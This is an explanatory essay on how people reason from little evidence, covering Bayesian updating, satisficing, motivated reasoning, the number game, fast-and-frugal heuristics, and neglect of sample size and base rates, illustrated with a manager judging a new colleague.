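# How People Judge from Scarce Evidence, Emotion and Dogma

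## What does it mean to judge from little evidence and from feeling?

People judge strangers, symptoms, job offers and news reports from a handful of observations, and they usually bring moods, hopes, loyalties and existing opinions to the judgment. Psychologists, philosophers, economists and statisticians have long studied how people reach conclusions under these conditions, how often the conclusions are right, and whether the mistakes come from too little information or from feeling.

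Suppose Ruth, who runs a small team in an insurance office, has met a new colleague, Paul, twice. He came to the first meeting on time, and the next day he sent the figures he had promised. At the second meeting he blamed a late report on someone who was not in the room. Ruth now has to decide whether to trust him with a client's confidential file, and she decides that she can.

Ruth's few observations don't support a conclusion by themselves. A promptly sent spreadsheet has no bearing on how Paul will treat a confidential file unless people who keep small promises also tend to keep large ones. Ruth assumes that they do. She also assumes that her firm mostly hires honest people, and that blaming an absent colleague is a minor fault. She held these background assumptions before Paul walked in. Her feelings also affect her judgment. Paul reminds her of an old friend, and she has too much work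 and badly wants to hand the file to somebody. A feeling, wish or attachment that works as a reason for a conclusion is an affective premise. Ruth would probably leave hers out if asked for her reasons.

In practice, evidence and feeling mix. If Ruth had felt uneasy about Paul, the unease might have been left over from a bad morning, or it might have been her reaction to something she noticed but could not name, such as a pause before an answer. In the second case, the feeling would carry some information. So reasoning from a feeling can lead to a true conclusion, and people who don't rely on feelings can still be wrong.

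### Evidence, priors and a small sum

Evidence is information that makes a claim more or less likely to be true. Paul's spreadsheet is evidence of his reliability only because reliable people send promised figures more often than unreliable people. If his manager had stood over him until he sent them, an unreliable person would have sent them too, and Ruth would have learned nothing about his reliability.

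The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the information is worthless for the question, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. The other number that matters is the prior, which is how probable a person takes the claim to be before seeing the new evidence. Bayesian updating, named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, consists in revising a belief by multiplying its prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

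posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016) works through a medical example in which 20% of patients have a disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 who are sick test positive, as do 24 of the 80 who are healthy, so 18 of the 42 positive results come from sick patients. A patient who tests positive is therefore still more likely to be healthy than sick, even though the test detects 90% of cases.

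Only the ratio matters. As Yudkowsky points out, a positive result from a test that looks much weaker, catching 60% of the sick and wrongly flagging 20% of the healthy, would move the odds just as much. A few observations can also change a judgment substantially. A further piece of evidence with a ratio of 3 would take the odds to 9 to 4 (69%), and one more would take them to 27 to 4 (87%). These figures hold only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others. If Paul's manager was watching him at both of Ruth's meetings, the second meeting adds little to the first.

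### Why updating serves as a yardstick

Researchers use this calculation as a standard for assessing people's conclusions, though nobody supposes that Ruth does it in her head. The case for that standard rests on two rules, which Hanti Lin sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2022). The first is that a person's degrees of belief should behave like probabilities, so that they are never negative and add up to 1 across all the possibilities. The second is that on learning something new, the person should drop to zero every possibility that the news rules out and multiply the rest by the same number, so that the total is 1 again. They use the same number because, if the news would be true in either of two remaining possibilities, it gives no reason to favor one over the other, so someone who thought one twice as likely as the other should still think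 so.

The best-known argument for the first rule uses betting. Suppose a man is 75% sure that a claim is true and also 30% sure that it is false. If he bets as he believes, he will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. He has spent $105 and exactly one ticket will pay, so he loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they have made a similar argument for the updating rule. One objection is that people who hate gambling may refuse good bets on things they firmly believe, so their bets don't always match their beliefs. Another is that losing money is a practical problem, while the argument is supposed to show what makes a belief reasonable.

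Partly for that reason, James Joyce argued in 1998 from accuracy. He scored each degree of belief by its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Whenever a set of beliefs breaks the probability rules, some other set would be closer to the truth however things turn out. The man who gives a claim 75% and its negation 30% would do slightly better with 72.5% and 27.5%, measured by the sum of squared distances, whether the claim is true or false.

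A standard of this kind defines what counts as correct judgment. It doesn't describe how people think or offer advice on how to do it. Gregory Wheeler, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* (2024), compares it to arithmetic. Peano's axioms define correct addition, but they don't describe how children add, and no teacher would use them to teach six-year-olds.

The yardstick leaves much open, especially where priors come from. In the medical example, the prior was a frequency that someone could look up, but Ruth has no table of how many people like Paul deserve trust. If she starts at 20%, a teammate starts at 80%, and both see evidence with a ratio of 3, she ends at 43% and he ends at 92%, so they still disagree even though both updated perfectly.

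A zoologist who has seen a hundred black ravens, and no others, expects the next one to be black, but the two rules alone do not require her to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some priors that satisfy every probability rule would make her less confident that the next raven is black. Subjective Bayesians accept this and allow any prior that obeys the rules. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Philosophers have long argued about that principle.

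A person's prior beliefs can themselves come from earlier wishes, which is a problem for studying how feeling affects judgment. In their review of the psychological literature, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note that weighing new evidence against old is a sound policy only if the person came by the old evidence soundly. That may not be the case, since people choose which sources to trust. Some psychologists therefore prefer a different standard, under which people should rate the quality of evidence in the same way whether or not they welcome its message. Experiments can show which standard people follow, but which one they should follow is a philosophical question.

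### Good enough answers

Perfect updating also requires more thinking than anyone can do. Under the rules of probability, a person must be certain of every logical truth, including those she has never worked out. The statistician Leonard Savage raised the problem in the 1960s with the example of someone who has to risk money on a distant digit of π. To comply with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize.

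The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon started from this sort of limit in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The "economic man" of the textbooks knows his options, can work out what follows from each, and can rank all the results on one consistent scale. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations, or could, when a choice is at all complex. He proposed studying the rationality available to creatures with limited information and computing power, which he later named bounded rationality. Time is also limited, and both searching and calculating use it up.

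Simon's main idea was that people look for an answer that is good enough and then stop. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but the offers come one at a time, and he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he takes the first that is at least $15,000. Simon called this satisficing, and he called the standard for a good enough answer an aspiration level. Satisficing can greatly shorten a search. Simon roughly estimated that in the middle of a chess game, eight further moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. A player who looks only for a clearly winning position, and checks the replies that might spoil it, could need to examine fewer than 100.

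*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), distinguishes satisficing from optimising with the cost of search included, the approach taken in the economist George Stigler's theory of search. Simon argued that to optimise in this way, the seller would have to estimate the costs and returns of further searching, in a situation that was already too complicated for him. With an aspiration level, he does not need this estimate. The level rises when good offers are plentiful and falls when they are scarce, and Simon allowed that in the long run the results might even match those of an optimiser.

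Simon wrote about choices, but psychologists have extended the idea to beliefs. Two meetings may be enough for Ruth if the file is dull and a leak would do little harm, but they would be too few if she were about to lend Paul her savings. When her conclusion differs from the one a perfect calculator would reach, part of the difference may be because she reasonably saved effort. A critic who ignores the effort that thinking takes will overestimate how irrational people are.

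When people cannot measure the results of a choice, other influences can shape their judgment. In the 1930s Simon studied the playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the public works department ran together. The two managers agreed on the programme's aims and did not seem to be fighting for territory, yet they constantly quarrelled over whether to spend money on maintenance or play supervision. Nobody could measure what a dollar bought in either case. The works manager saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation manager saw it as a place where children play with adult guidance. Each reasoned sensibly from his own picture. Simon added that when results are this hard to measure, self-interest and the drive for power can also shape the picture, "in subtle, and not so subtle, ways".

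### Mistakes with and without a wish

Suppose Ruth is wrong about Paul. She may have made either of two kinds of error, which look alike to an observer. Without wanting any particular conclusion, she may have wrongly treated two meetings he had time to prepare for as a fair sample of his conduct, or started from a prior that fitted her last firm better than this one. An indifferent stranger with the same information could make the same mistakes. Or she may have made light of the episode with the absent colleague because she wanted to be rid of the file.

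Social psychologists argued for decades over this distinction, which they called "hot" versus "cold" cognition. Ziva Kunda recounts in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that early researchers assumed people believe what they want to believe. Critics in the 1970s replied that "cold" reasoning, without any influence from desire, could explain every result. Someone who credits his success to talent, for example, may find talent the most likely explanation given what he already thinks of himself. The critics' point still stands, because people very often already believe what they want to be true, so a judgment that looks biased could come from either the desire or the prior belief.

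Kunda's terms have become standard. A person with an accuracy goal aims to reach a correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal aims to reach a particular conclusion. Motivated reasoning, in the usual narrow sense, is reasoning in which a directional goal shifts the conclusion. On Kunda's account, the goal can shift it only as far as the person can find a justification that looks reasonable. A person can have both goals at once. For example, Ruth may want to be right about Paul and also want him to be trustworthy. Hutmacher and colleagues treat the strength of each wish separately. An accuracy goal does not guarantee accuracy, since a person who tries harder with a bad method may only apply that method more thoroughly.

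An affective premise does not always involve a directional goal, which is a wish to reach a particular conclusion. If a quarrel at home has left Ruth irritable, her mood may work as a reason for judging Paul harshly, even though she has no wish to find fault with him.

A person holds a belief, true or false, as dogma when no evidence she could realistically meet would change it. Great confidence is not enough, since a geologist may be all but certain that the Earth is billions of years old and still be able to describe measurements that would make her doubt it. Suppose one of Ruth's teammates believes that everybody from Paul's former firm is a crook. The teammate takes Paul's bad behaviour as confirmation and his good behaviour as a sign of cunning, so nothing Paul could do would count in his favour. In Bayesian terms, the limiting case is a prior of exactly zero, which no likelihood ratio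 can raise because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

People have worried about this for at least four centuries. In *New Organon* (1620), the English philosopher Francis Bacon wrote that the human understanding is "no dry light", because the will and the feelings affect it: "For what a man had rather were true he more readily believes." He added that once people adopt an opinion, whether because others hold it or because it pleases them, they bend everything else to support it, and overlook contrary cases or explain them away with fine distinctions. His remedy was for people to set their notions aside for a while and get used to the facts. In Bayesian terms, people can follow that advice only partway, because someone with no notions at all would have no prior to update, and seeing a hundred black ravens would give her no view about the next one. Ruth, who has only two meetings to go on,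 depends on her notions far more than a naturalist who can observe for years.

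## How can people learn so much from a few examples?

The role of background assumptions in learning is easier to see in a number puzzle than in Ruth's judgment of Paul. Suppose a hidden rule accepts some numbers and rejects others, and a learner is told only that it accepts 16. The rule might be "even numbers", "square numbers", "powers of two" or "numbers ending in 6". *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) adds odder candidates, such as "97 and 16", and infinitely many others would fit. More examples eliminate some candidates but never leave only one, because "exactly these numbers and no others" always fits.

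Anyone who goes beyond the examples therefore relies on assumptions that the examples do not supply. Machine learning researchers use the term "inductive bias" for the assumptions that let a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. The term does not imply a fault. Ruth's inductive bias includes the assumption that people who keep small promises also keep large ones.

No inductive bias suits every situation. *Cognitive success*, a paper on how to justify methods of reasoning, traces this point to the philosopher David Hume and notes that researchers in learning theory and machine learning have since proved versions of it. A learner whose assumptions happen to fit its surroundings can learn a lot from three or four examples, but in other surroundings the same learner would reach wrong conclusions just as quickly.

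### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum turned the puzzle about 16 into an experiment. He told eight people that a computer program accepted certain numbers up to 100, showed them one or more randomly chosen numbers that it accepted, and asked how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. Given only 16, people rated most numbers about equally, with a slight preference for similar ones, such as 8 over 9 and 17 over 87. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they were nearly certain that the program accepted the other powers of two and rejected everything else, even though "even numbers" and "all numbers under 80" also fit those four examples.

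Tenenbaum explained the jump by what he called the size principle. There are 6 powers of two in the range (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers. If the program accepts powers of two and the examples are random draws from what it accepts, each draw had a 1 in 6 chance of being the number that came up. If it accepts all even numbers, the chance was 1 in 50. A single example therefore favours the narrower rule by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, and the ratios multiply:

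likelihood ratio after four examples = (50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800

Four random even numbers would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. After seeing four powers of two, even someone who began by thinking "even numbers" ten times as likely as "powers of two" would favour powers of two by about 480 to 1.

Priors are still necessary. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" accepts only the four numbers people saw, so the size principle favors it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Nobody guesses it, because people consider such a contrived rule very improbable to begin with. The calculation also assumes that the examples are random draws. If the experimenter had decided to show only powers of two, whatever the program accepted, the examples would favor neither rule.

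Tenenbaum built a model with 5,083 possible rules, some mathematical and some simple ranges such as "numbers between 16 and 23". To predict the rating for a new number, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the rules that include it. After one example, many rules were still plausible, so the ratings varied gradually from number to number. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one rule was much more probable than the rest, and the ratings went to nearly 0 or 1. The examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit no simple mathematical rule but left many overlapping ranges plausible, and both the model's and people's ratings decreased with distance from the examples. The model's predictions matched people's ratings with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). A version that ignored how many numbers each rule includes reached 0.74, and one that always chose the narrowest rule reached 0.47.

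He found the same pattern when people learned invented words from photographs. After seeing one toy animal labelled a "blicket", they generalised the word loosely, but after seeing three dalmatians with that label, they mostly kept it for dalmatians.

Eight people is a small sample, and later tests have given mixed results. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested the principle more directly and found support for it across varied data sets. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a much larger set of number-game answers, covering 255 sets of examples, and removed parts of Tenenbaum's model one at a time. They scored each version by its distance from people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The standard version scored 0.36, and a version without the size principle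 did slightly better, at 0.33. A version that used only the single most probable rule scored 0.60, and one without priors scored 0.66. On these data, the model needed priors and averaging over many rules to match people's answers closely, but the size principle did not improve the match.

In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (August 2026), Lake, Jagadish and Jiang trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numerical settings, to imitate Tenenbaum's model. They then trained it further on people's answers to 178 of the example sets, so that it could learn whatever the model had missed. On 51 sets it had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.66 for Tenenbaum's model. The correlation was 0.54 for a network trained only on people's answers.

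When the program accepts 66 and 78, for example, Tenenbaum's model gives most weight to multiples of 6. There are 16 of those, so two examples favour them over the even numbers by about 10 to 1. People mostly missed that rule or found it unconvincing, and the tuned network gave far more weight to "even numbers". It also gave some weight to "ending in 6", which Tenenbaum's model excludes because 78 doesn't end in 6. Lake and colleagues again found that people learning logical rules about coloured shapes preferred simpler rules than the Bayesian model predicted. Some people who were asked to learn "the largest blue object in the set" leaned towards "blue". People do narrow their guesses as examples accumulate, but they prefer familiar properties and tolerate exceptions more than the size principle allows.

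### Guessing how things will turn out

Number rules are artificial, but in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) tested whether people's priors about ordinary life match the world. They gave 350 undergraduates short questions, each containing a single figure. One asked how much a film would take in total if it had taken $10 million so far. Others asked about the life span of a man of a given age, the length of a poem from which a friend had quoted the fifth line, or the baking time of a cake already in the oven. Each student saw one of five figures for each topic, and the researchers compared the median answers with those of an ideal Bayesian who knew the real distributions, which they took from public records.

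The ideal answer depends on the shape of the distribution. Life spans cluster around 75 years, so the best guess for a man of 18 or 39 is about 75, while a man of 75 probably has several years left and a man of 96 not many. Film takings have no such centre, because most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. In the simplest description of such a pattern, the prior probability of a total falls in proportion to that total raised to a power γ. If the figure a person hears is equally likely to come from any point in the film's earnings, a smaller total makes that figure more probable, just as a smaller rule did in the number game. For a film that has taken t so far, the two assumptions together give

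probability that the total exceeds T = (t/T)^γ

The best guess is the value that the total is equally likely to be above or below. This is T = 2^(1/γ) × t, where t is the amount so far. For real films, T is about 1.5 times the takings so far, so $40 million suggests a total of about $60 million. Using the same multiplier for life spans would be absurd, since it would predict that a girl of 10 will die at 15 and her grandfather of 75 will live to 112.

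Students' median answers for life spans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths and the terms of members of Congress were reportedly indistinguishable from the ideal ones, and their answers on cakes were close. They overestimated the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. In a follow-up, 35 students gave a median of 30 years for a typical reign, nearly twice the true figure. When the calculation used that mistaken prior, its predictions matched the students' answers. The students apparently knew roughly what sort of quantity a reign is, perhaps by analogy with modern monarchs, but were wrong about its size.

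A median over many people may hide how little each of them knows. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, a reply that reused the original paper's title, reproduced the results with a model in which each person remembers just two cases. Asked how long a 50-year-old man will live, someone who remembers two relatives dying at 40 and 80 ignores the first, because the man is already older than that, and answers 80. If the man is older than both remembered ages, the person adds a fixed proportion to his age. Each person's guesses would be crude, but the group's guesses together resemble those of someone who knows the whole distribution. The model fitted the 2006 data slightly better than the Bayesian one did.

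*The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) tested whether people rely on a full prior distribution or only a few remembered cases. Each of 35 participants answered 20 linked questions on each of eight topics. If a participant predicted that a film would take $60 million in total, the computer picked a random figure between zero and $60 million and later presented it as another film's takings so far. It can be proved that a Bayesian's answers in such a chain will eventually be distributed like her prior, whatever figure she started from. Someone who relied on two remembered cases would instead give the smaller one every time once the figure she was shown fell below it.

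People did not get stuck, since in the last ten questions about films, 34 of the 35 still gave higher predictions for higher figures. Across topics, the distributions of answers were mostly close to what the Bayesian model predicted from the real distributions. The two-case model did about as well on poems and life spans but much worse on film takings and pharaohs. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledged that their results can't exclude one version of the memory account, in which a person remembers many cases but uses a new small sample of them for each question.

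Other critics objected to the ideal predictions against which people's answers were judged. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, pointed out that films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days, so nobody ever heard that it had taken $10 million. If the calculation allowed for this, the ideal predictions would be lower, and the students' answers would count as overestimates. Similarly, people's favourite lines of poetry are usually the first or the last, and a model that takes this into account gives quite different predictions for poem lengths. Marcus and Davis also argued that researchers tend to report the tasks that suit the theory. People judge well whether a tower of blocks will fall, but many go wrong on a balance beam, which involves the same physics, because they count the weights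 and ignore their distance from the pivot.

The objection about films is strong because the 2006 paper claimed that people's predictions were optimal, not just that a Bayesian model could describe them. The chained questions do not answer this objection, because they recover people's priors only if people treat each figure as equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the total, which is the assumption in dispute.

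Bowers and Davis (2012) complained more generally that modellers can fit the data by altering priors, likelihoods and other components in too many arbitrary ways. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that most Bayesian models are a way of generating hypotheses to test and do not imply that people are optimal. They named the everyday prediction study as one of the rare exceptions, and agreed that claims of optimality need strong constraints. In the 2026 number-game test, freely chosen priors barely improved the model's predictions. When Lake and colleagues fitted a separate prior for each of its 5,084 rules to people's answers, its correlation with the answers to new example sets rose from 0.66 to 0.67. Fitting the likelihoods as well, which took more than half a million adjustable numbers, raised the correlation to 0.78.

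### Rules that leave information out

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues offer a different explanation. They developed Simon's idea of the good-enough answer into a set of "fast and frugal" rules that deliberately ignore most of the available information. In their view, these rules are often both quicker and more accurate than thorough calculation. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argued in *Homo Heuristicus* that when a simple rule is more accurate, a complex strategy would have no advantage even if thinking took no time or effort.

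The best known of the rules is take-the-best, which helps a person judge which of two things scores higher on something she can't look up. She needs a few cues and a rough idea of their validity, meaning how often each cue alone has pointed to the right answer in past comparisons. She starts with the most valid cue and works down the list until one separates the two options, then chooses the option it favours and ignores the remaining cues. Suppose she wants to predict a football match between Germany and England, and ranks the cues as league position, the result of their last match, home advantage and recent goals. The teams are level in the league, but Germany won their last match, so she picks Germany, even though England are at home and have scored more goals lately. Someone using tallying, another of these rules, would count the cues on each side and pick England by two to one.

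*Model complexity*, by Jason Collins, describes a contest that Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran between such rules and multiple regression, the standard statistical method for combining cues. Regression gives each cue a weight, allowing for overlap between cues, so that the weighted total fits past cases as closely as possible. The contest covered 20 real data sets, on subjects ranging from school dropout rates to the fertility of fish. When the methods were tested on the data they had been fitted to, regression got an average of 77% of comparisons right and take-the-best got 75%. On new cases from the same data sets, take-the-best got 71% right and regression 68%. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per comparison, while regression used all of them, an average of 7.7.

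The usual explanation is a trade-off between bias and variance. Imagine that many people learn the same task, each from a separate small sample. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the gap between their average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much their predictions differ from one another because their samples differ. For a numerical prediction, the expected squared error is

error = bias² + variance + noise

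where noise is the part that nobody could predict. A flexible method such as regression can represent almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but with few cases it also fits the accidents of the sample, which raises its variance. A rigid method misses some of the real pattern but is steadier. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) give the example of a shop that writes off any customer who has bought nothing for nine months. That rule probably has high bias, but the shop has only one number to estimate from its records. They criticise researchers who pursue low bias and forget about variance.

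This explanation implies that the advantage should shrink as evidence accumulates, and it does. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed one of the 20 data sets, on house prices, and found that take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100.

Parpart and colleagues then showed that the frugal rules are extreme cases of Bayesian inference. They began with regression and added a prior that the weights are small, assuming that a person already knows which way each cue points. With a weak prior, this is close to ordinary regression. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero and become more nearly equal. A choice between two options depends only on which one the total favours, so with an infinitely strong prior the method makes the same choices as tallying. A prior that instead suppresses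 the overlap between cues leads to take-the-best as it becomes infinitely strong. In both cases, no amount of data can correct what the rule ignores, because the prior is infinitely strong.

The researchers tried the whole range of strengths on the 20 data sets, and a prior of middling strength did best on every one. They concluded that ignoring information is never the best policy, and that frugal rules succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly match the world. This persuasively answers the claim that less information is better in itself. It is a weaker objection to the practical advice to use such rules, since someone facing a new problem doesn't know in advance how strong the prior should be, and take-the-best still takes far less effort. The simulations also can't show how people reach their judgments. As Parpart and colleagues acknowledge, a person who appears to follow take-the-best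 may be weighing all the cues under a strong prior.

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, studied when people use which rule. They built a model that learns strategies for a given setting while limiting how much it computes. When given advance information about which cues mattered most, the model came to rely on a single good cue, much as take-the-best does. When given only the direction in which each cue pointed, it weighted the cues equally. When given neither, it worked out weights for several cues and combined them. People's choices followed the same pattern in three experiments with paired comparisons.

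## Do people notice how little evidence they have?

A person can judge well from a few observations if her background assumptions fit the case, as the students who guessed life spans and film takings did. She should still be less sure of her conclusion than if she had seen more. She has to notice how few observations she has, how common the thing she suspects is, and whether any evidence is missing. Ruth, who is deciding whether to trust Paul after two meetings, could rely on those meetings as if they were twenty, forget how rare dishonest colleagues are, or fail to wonder why his old manager's reference mentions only his punctuality. In most of the experiments on these mistakes, people had no stake beyond getting the answer right, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the results.

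### Small samples

In 1971 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the answers of 84 researchers to a questionnaire about statistics. In one question, quoted by Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022) in *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*, an experiment on 20 people has given a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. The researchers had to estimate the probability that a new group of 10 people, analysed by itself, would also give a significant result.

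The typical answer was about 85%, but the right one is slightly below 50%. The strength of the first result was z = 2.23, where z measures how far a result lies from what chance produces on average. If the real effect is as large as it looked, z grows with the square root of the number of people, so a group half the size would on average give

z = 2.23 / √2 ≈ 1.58

The test in the question requires a score of about 1.64. An average result would fall just short of that, so the new group has slightly less than an even chance of passing. Only 9 of the 84 researchers gave an answer between 40% and 60%.

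Another question concerned 50 children chosen at random from a city where the average IQ is 100. The first child tested has an IQ of 150. The expected average for the whole sample is now (150 + 49 × 100) / 50 = 101, but many people said 100, as if the other 49 children would make up for the first. This small error comes from the same idea, which Tversky and Kahneman called belief in the "law of small numbers". Under the law of large numbers, a big random sample is very likely to resemble its population, and people expect the same of a small one.

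Their best-known example needs no statistical training. A town has two hospitals, with about 45 births a day in the larger and 15 in the smaller. Over a year, which hospital will have more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys? Of 95 undergraduates, 53 said the two would have about the same number, and the rest split evenly between the hospitals. The answer is the smaller hospital, with about 55 such days a year compared with about 25 at the larger. The chance of at least 10 boys in 15 births is about 15%, while the chance of at least 28 in 45 is about 7%.

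Bishop and colleagues put similar questions to 100 people who had studied life or social sciences at university. Six of the quiz questions depended on sample size. Each had four options, so guessing at random would score 1.5 on average. The two halves of the group averaged 1.7 and 1.96. A fifth of the participants scored zero, and only two got more than four right. Participants gave 71 wrong answers to the questions modelled on the hospital problem, and in 50 of them they chose the option that sample size made no difference.

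The researchers then tried to teach the point through experience. Participants played a game in which dots on a screen stood for the scores of a treated and an untreated group. In half of the 80 rounds the treatment raised scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and in the other half it had no effect. Each round started with 10 dots per group, and the number doubled every two seconds until it reached 320. Players could answer at any point, and they won or lost money depending on whether they were right. They improved over the session, and 38% said they had learned to wait for larger samples. But they did no better on a second version of the quiz than on the first, and this included the players who had improved most in the game.

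Some of the wrong answers surprised Bishop and colleagues. Two pairs of questions were worded identically except that one sample had 10 cases and the other had 160. Few people said that sample size was irrelevant. On one pair, many asked for more data, but they did so about as often with 160 cases, which were plenty, as with 10, which were too few. They seem to have learned that asking for more data is respectable, but not how much data is enough.

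When Benjamin, Moore and Rabin paid people for accurate answers about coin flips, participants overestimated how often short sequences come out balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how often large samples come out close to half heads. So people can trust small samples too much and large ones too little.

Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1997 that most people know a larger sample gives a better estimate of an average, but go wrong when they have to imagine how results would vary across many samples, as the hospital problem requires. Seeing this variation seems to help. Bishop and colleagues describe an experiment by Morey and Hoekstra in which scientists judged which of two groups of elves made more toys, and could look at displays of what chance alone would produce. When there was no real difference, 86% correctly said so.

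The 1971 survey is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers?”*, Syed (2023) calls it "shockingly sparse on details" about its method and participants, and says he knew of no replication. He wrote this while recommending a plan by Hong and Feldman to put reworded versions of the questions to ordinary people, with samples of different sizes. The plan was accepted in June 2023, before data collection, and no results appear to have been published yet. The case for sample-size neglect currently rests more on the hospital problem and later versions of it.

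Scientists, too, may fail to notice how little evidence they have. In the 1960s the statistician Jacob Cohen examined 70 studies in a psychology journal and found that, on average, they had a 48% chance of detecting an effect of medium size. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer repeated the exercise 27 years later and found no improvement. Bishop and colleagues suspect that researchers keep running small studies because small samples feel adequate to them, though tight budgets would have the same effect. A firm prior belief makes the problem worse. According to *“Belief in the law of small numbers” as a way to understand the continuing appeal of junk science* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, researchers who are convinced that an effect is real put every failure down to noise and never consider that the effect may sometimes be absent.

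### Base rates

The base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant population, often supplies the prior. In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. They asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease if nothing is known about her symptoms.

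Suppose the test never misses a real case. Of 1,000 people, the one who is sick tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 who are healthy. That makes 51 positive results, of which one is real, so the answer is about 2%. The odds form gives the same result:

posterior odds = (1 / 999) × (100% / 5%) = 20 / 999 ≈ 0.02

Eleven of the 60 gave this answer. Nearly half said 95%, which would be about right if half the people tested had the disease. A positive result on this test is far stronger evidence than one in the earlier medical example, but a person who tests positive is much less likely to have the disease because it is so much rarer.

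Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, but people don't ignore base rates everywhere. In a 1973 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, some participants learned that a group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Participants used these numbers correctly when asked about a randomly chosen member they knew nothing else about. When they read a short personality sketch, both sets of participants gave nearly the same answers, even though the odds should have differed by a factor of more than five. One sketch described a man called Dick, who was married, able, and well liked by his colleagues. Nothing in it distinguished an engineer from a lawyer, so participants should have put the probability that he was an engineer at 70% or 30%, depending on the numbers they were given, but the typical answer in both sets was 50%.

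People also give more weight to a base rate that seems to explain something. Tversky and Kahneman wrote a problem about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness, who is right 80% of the time, says the cab was blue. The witness would correctly identify a blue cab 12% of the time and mistake a green cab for a blue one 17% of the time, so the chance that the cab was blue is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or 41%. Most people said 80%. In another version, the two companies were the same size, but green cabs caused 85% of the accidents. The correct answer is still 41%, but the typical answer fell to 60%, presumably because people now inferred that the green company's drivers were careless.

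People also make better use of rates they have learned from experience. Nobody told the students in the life-span study how long people live, yet their guesses closely reflected it. In a 1996 review of the research, Jonathan Koehler concluded that people rarely ignore base rates altogether, and that the size of the error depends heavily on how the problem is posed. He also doubted that textbook problems always have one correct base rate. A doctor usually tests patients who have come in with a complaint, and the disease may be much more common among them than 1 in 1,000, so starting from a higher figure would be good judgment. That argument doesn't apply to the Harvard question, which excluded symptoms.

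When Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) stated the same problems in natural frequencies instead of percentages, the share of correct answers rose from 16% to 46%. Natural frequencies are counts of cases as a person might meet them one by one, such as the 1 sick person and the 50 healthy people who test positive in the medical example. They make the calculation shorter because the counts already include the base rate. Someone who knows that 1 positive result is real and 50 are false can answer correctly without the figure of 1 in 1,000, while someone given percentages has to factor it in.

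Researchers disagree about why natural frequencies help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that human minds are adapted to counting cases, because people encountered frequencies long before percentages existed. Others think counts make it easier to see that true positives are a subset of all positives, and that a good diagram would work as well. A 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found an average success rate of 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies, so most people still got the answer wrong with either format.

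### Evidence that someone left out

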